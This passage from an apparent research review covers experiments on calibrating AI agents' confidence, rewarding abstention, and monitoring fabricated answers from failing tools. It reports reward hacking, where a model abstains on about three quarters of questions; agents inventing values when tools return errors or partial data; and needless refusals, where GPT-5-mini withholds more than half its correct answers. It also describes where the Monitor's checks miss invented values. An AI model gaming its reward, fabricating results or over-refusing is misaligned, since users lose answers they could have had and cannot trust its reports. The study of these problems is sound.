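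On six other sets of questions, the ECE averaged 0.21 with the penalty, 0.46 with the ordinary reward and 0.40 for the base model. The penalty's benefit therefore carried over to new questions, but the model's confidence there was still off by about 21 points on average. Changing the reward also improved calibration more than prompting for reflection did. Prompting the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty reduced its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the model trained with the penalty reached 0.09 without such analysis.

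Xuan and colleagues trained three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters to search a fixed copy of Wikipedia. The table shows results for the smallest, Qwen2.5-3B, on SimpleQA-verified, a cleaned-up selection of SimpleQA questions. The model had not trained on these questions.

| Training reward | Right answers | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 34.8% | 0.610 | 0.702 |
| Brier penalty, full weight | 21.2% | 0.027 | 0.983 |
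| Brier penalty, one-third weight | 35.8% | 0.203 | 0.740 |
| Separated reward | 36.6% | 0.192 | 0.763 |

The separated reward cut the ECE by 68% here, the largest reduction in the study. Across the other combinations of model and question set, the reductions ranged from 23% to 66%, and accuracy stayed about the same or rose. AUROC rose too, which rescaling the confidence alone could not have done.

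The full Brier penalty gave the best calibration but reduced the number of right answers by more than a third, which Xuan and colleagues call reward hacking. The figures in that row exactly match those of an agent that gave 100% confidence to all its right answers and to wrong answers on 2.7% of the questions, and 0% to its answers on the other 76%. Such an agent has in effect learned to abstain on three quarters of the questions, and it is right about 89% of the time on the rest. That is too cautious for many uses, but someone who mainly wants to avoid errors might prefer it to the agent in the last row.

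The gains were smaller on hard tasks. Xuan and colleagues also trained a code-using agent with the separated reward, and its ECE on AIME 2024 math problems fell only from 0.692 to 0.573. The exact formula may matter less than having some reward for accurate confidence. Hathidara compared six such rewards for agents in simulated environments and could not tell their results apart, because repeated runs with one formula differed about as much as runs with different formulas.

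These experiments used small models and short answers that a program could mark. They don't show whether the same rewards would work for a frontier model writing a long report, in which one confidence value would have to cover dozens of claims.

### Giving credit for "I don't know"

An agent with calibrated confidence may still show the user a claim that it rates only 20% likely to be right. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models to withhold such claims by giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. Like a confidence target in a test, this scoring makes answering better than abstaining, on average, only when the chance of being right is above 50%.

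The table shows the results of training Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG, a collection of factual questions, with retrieved documents in the prompt. In the second row, an abstention scores −1, the same as an error.

| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| −1 | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
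| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

This experiment comes close to the test proposed earlier for the incentive explanation. It changed only the credit for abstaining and kept the model, the questions and the rewards for right and wrong answers the same. Each increase in that credit reduced the share of wrong answers. The result shows that rewards of this kind can create or remove a good deal of guessing. It doesn't show how much guessing the model's original training had caused, because the starting model had already been through post-training.

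Wei and colleagues conclude that zero is the best reward for abstaining, but they judge this by right answers minus wrong ones, the same score that the zero-reward model trained on. If a wrong answer did three times as much harm as a right one did good, the model trained with a reward of +0.5 would do better. The method also worked on a 70-billion-parameter model, reducing its wrong answers from 28.6% to 21.0% on average across four question sets while its accuracy stayed at about 51%.

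Training of this kind depends heavily on the grader. Wei and colleagues normally used a language model to mark the answers. When they switched to a simple rule-based grader, the model learned to abstain on about 96% of the questions and got almost none right. The rule-based grader probably rejected right answers because of their wording, which made abstaining look safer than it was.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compared training the answering model with training a separate selector. The study used Qwen3-14B without search, and a scoring rule under which answering scores better on average than abstaining only when the chance of being right exceeds a stated threshold. The selector was a second version of the model, trained to judge whether a proposed answer was correct. Software showed the answer only if the selector's estimate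 of the chance that it was correct was above the threshold.

| Method on TriviaQA, average of two thresholds | Questions answered | Errors among answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | 79.4% | 42.9% |
| Four versions of reinforcement learning | 27.5–46.3% | 22.1–31.0% |
| Original model's own estimate, calibrated | 20.2% | 23.0% |
| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% |

Reinforcement learning made the model much more cautious, but on average none of the four versions scored as well as a filter based on the original model's own estimates. The differences between the four versions varied too much from run to run to show which was best. The selector did better than the filter, showing the user about 26 right answers per 100 questions instead of 16, while both showed between four and five wrong ones.

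Terven and colleagues point out that a penalty for answering can't teach a model to say "I don't know" if the model never says it during training. Their reinforcement learning method compares several attempts at the same question, so if every attempt gives an answer, the penalty lowers all the scores equally and doesn't change the comparison. Their training was also brief, with 504 questions per run.

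The selector's advantage only partly carried over to NQ-Open, another set of factual questions. There, 43% of the answers it let through were marked wrong, and it scored slightly worse than a system that always abstains. Some of the answers marked wrong were probably right. In a partial review of 150 responses from both sets, 40 that the automatic grader had marked as errors were correct.

In the earlier experiment, Damani and colleagues got better calibration by training the answering model with the Brier penalty than by training separate classifiers to judge its answers. The trained model had an ECE of 0.03 on familiar questions and 0.21 on unfamiliar ones, compared with 0.07 and 0.24 for the best classifier. Their model trained on about forty times as many questions as were used in each of Terven and colleagues' reinforcement-learning runs, which may partly explain why the results differ.

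### A monitor that checks the answer against the transcript

A selector that sees only a question and an answer can't use the tool returns. For their broken-tool tasks, Kaynar and colleagues built a Monitor that can. Once an error has appeared in the transcript, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reviews each step and may advise the agent, for example to stop repeating a call that can't succeed. When the agent submits its final answer, the Monitor goes through four checks:

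1. A program picks out the main values in the answer and looks for them in the tool returns. If none of them appears there, it rejects the answer.
2. If the answer contains no value to look for, the program asks the agent to restate its result and checks the new version.
3. For sums, averages and counts, the program recalculates the result from the rows the agent retrieved and rejects the answer if the two differ. It does this before rejecting anything under the first check, because a correct total may not appear in any tool return.
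4. A language model decides whether the answer has drifted to a different question from the one in the task. Its instructions tell it not to judge the numbers.

A rejected answer goes back to the agent with advice, and the agent may revise it once. A correct answer rejected by mistake therefore isn't necessarily lost.

The Monitor cut fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8% of runs and raised correct recovery from 45.6% to 56.3%. Without the fourth check, fabrication was 13.4% and correct recovery was 54.7%. Most of the gain in correct answers came from the two weakest agents, with Llama-3.1-8B rising from 19% to 39% and Llama-3.1-70B from 33% to 55%. Some of this gain probably came from a stronger model's advice during the run rather than from checking claims. Claude Haiku 4.5 fabricated less often (down 6.9 percentage points) but also answered correctly less often (down 5.7 points).

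An early version of the monitor simply asked a model whether the final answer was fabricated. Of its 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 of right ones. Kaynar and colleagues explain that the model was judging correctness without a way to verify it. The mix of answers also matters, because right answers outnumbered fabrications by more than two to one without a monitor. A judge could therefore be three times as likely to reject a fabrication as a right answer and still reject nearly as many right answers as fabrications.

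The Monitor did little about truncated data, which had caused the most fabrication. When tools returned partial data, fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%, and without the fourth check it didn't fall at all. The Monitor never acted in 224 of the 324 runs, since a shortened table produces no error to trigger it. The checks on the final answer can't catch this either, because if the agent correctly adds up half the rows, the program adds up the same half and gets the same total.

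The first check can also miss invented values, because a claim needs only one matching value to pass. If the shop's agent says that the parcel shipped on 3 March and will arrive on 6 March, but only the shipping date appears in the tool return, the invented arrival date could pass too. Checking every value separately would catch it but would also reject more legitimate inferences, such as "yesterday".

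Kaynar and colleagues also tested a much simpler remedy, an instruction telling agents to report missing data and never invent a value. It cut fabrication from 17.3% to 13.7%, more than half the reduction achieved with the Monitor, but correct recovery fell slightly, to 44.9%.

### Prompts, labels and training for unreliable tools

Yang and colleagues tried to stop agents from adopting corrupted tool returns. Such returns would pass the Monitor's checks because the wrong value is in the transcript. They tested three instructions on six models. In Compare, they told the model to weigh a return against its own knowledge and the limits of the task. In Verify, they told it to check conflicting returns with more tool calls. In Disclose, they told it to report conflicts and explain the basis of its answer. The table gives the models' accuracy when the returns were correct and the share of corrupted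 returns they adopted.

| Tool and measure | No instruction | Compare | Verify | Disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, accuracy | 94.2% | 90.9% | 94.2% | 93.3% |
| Search, adoption | 75.4% | 67.6% | 70.0% | 72.0% |
| Sub-agent, accuracy | 68.1% | 63.7% | 69.9% | 66.4% |
| Sub-agent, adoption | 39.0% | 29.3% | 35.2% | 38.0% |
| Code, accuracy | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Code, adoption | 40.2% | 31.2% | 30.4% | 38.6% |

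Compare reduced adoption most for search and the sub-agent, but it also made models rely less on good returns. For search, it prevented 7.8 adoptions per hundred corrupted returns and lost 3.3 right answers per hundred correct returns. If both count equally, Compare does more good than harm only when more than about 30% of search returns are wrong, and the figure for the sub-agent is similar. Few people would keep using a tool that unreliable, so Verify is the better choice for an ordinary agent, although models using it still adopted 70% of the corrupted search results.

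Labels on search results had a smaller effect. Yang and colleagues attached a source or a reliability rating to corrupted results and told six models to take it into account. On average, the models adopted the corrupted results 75.4% of the time without labels, 70.3% when the label said that reliability was low and 74.9% when it said high. The named source hardly mattered, with adoption at 72.2% for Reuters and 71.1% for X. The researchers labelled only corrupted results, so the test doesn't show how many correct ones a "low" label would lead models to reject. A search provider would also need a way to tell which results deserve that label.

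Post-training did no better than the prompts. The researchers trained three open models on examples with correct and corrupted search results, using several standard methods. Preference training, which ranked resisting a corrupted result above adopting it, lowered adoption of corrupted results in all three models, but by only 1.1 to 4.7 points, and slightly reduced accuracy with correct results. Supervised training on examples of successful resistance raised adoption in two of the three models. In GPT-OSS-20B, adoption rose from 68.8% to 78.6%, and accuracy with correct results fell from 94.5% to 85.6%.

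Reinforcement learning that rewarded right answers under both conditions slightly improved one model and made the other two slightly worse. An agent that has read only a plausible wrong answer often can't give the right one, so it has little chance of being rewarded. Giving credit for reporting a conflict or abstaining, as Wei and colleagues did, might work better, but Yang and colleagues did not try it.

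The last method they tested was activation steering, which adds a fixed direction to a model's activations while it writes. They calculated the average difference between activations after corrupted code output and activations after correct output, then added it at varying strengths on 100 new arithmetic problems. At a low strength, Qwen3-30B adopted fewer wrong values and gave more right answers, without losing accuracy when the output was correct. GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-4-31B also adopted fewer wrong values, but without a similar gain in right answers. At the highest strength, all three models became less accurate even when the output was correct.

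The weak results of steering are a little surprising, because the linear probes described earlier could distinguish corrupted code output from correct output almost perfectly in the same models. The results may be weak because an agent that rejects a wrong value still has to find the right one, and steering it towards distrust doesn't supply that value.

### Extra calls and needless refusals

The Monitor averaged 6.4 model calls per run, on top of the agent's own 11 steps. Most of these calls reviewed steps rather than the final answer, where the checks in code need at most one further call. Adversarial self-review also takes a lot of compute, as the earlier coding experiments showed. A developer could reserve the full Monitor for tasks where a wrong answer does serious harm and run only the checks in code elsewhere, which would keep some of the benefit with few extra calls.

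Needless abstention is harder to notice than extra calls, because a user who reads "I don't know" can't tell whether the model would have been right. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) measured it by asking models for a best guess after each abstention. Telling GPT-5-mini that it could say "I don't know" cut the share of questions it answered from 97% to 29%, and it withheld more than half of the answers it would have got right. Llama-3-8B answered 0.2% of the questions.

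Zong and colleagues got a better balance with a more detailed prompt. They asked the model for a confidence estimate, listed principles of honest speech, and announced a score of 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining. GPT-5-mini then answered 56% of the questions and kept 81% of the answers it would have got right. Those payoffs favor answering only when the chance of being right is above 70%, but 35.5% of the answers it gave were wrong. Selecting the same number of answers by the model's stated confidence gave a slightly lower error rate, 32.3%, so the announced payoffs added little for this model.

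### Claims the transcript cannot settle

An outside check can compare an answer only with the evidence the check has. *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) tested a gate that blocked answers with weak support. The gate measured whether repeated answers agreed, whether they stayed the same when the question was reworded, and how many of their words appeared in the supplied text. When two sources contradicted each other, the gate let GPT-4o give an unjustified answer in seven cases out of ten. The model had picked one source and repeated it consistently, so the answer looked well supported.

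Telling the model to abstain when the evidence was insufficient prevented those errors but led it to refuse one of the ten answerable questions. The models were old and the test had only ten questions of each kind, so the percentages are unreliable. The gate's weakness extends beyond this test, though, because agreement with a source doesn't show that the source is right. Bronder's rule avoids this problem by checking whether missing evidence could change the answer, but it works only where a program can list the possibilities.

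Claims from stored knowledge, such as the shop agent's remark that DHL is a German company, cause the opposite problem, because a strict check against the transcript would reject them even when they are true. The check can send such claims to a search engine, which requires another call and may return a wrong page, or it can let them through and rely on the model's confidence. Only training can make that confidence itself more accurate, and there is still only weak evidence that it does so reliably on unfamiliar questions.
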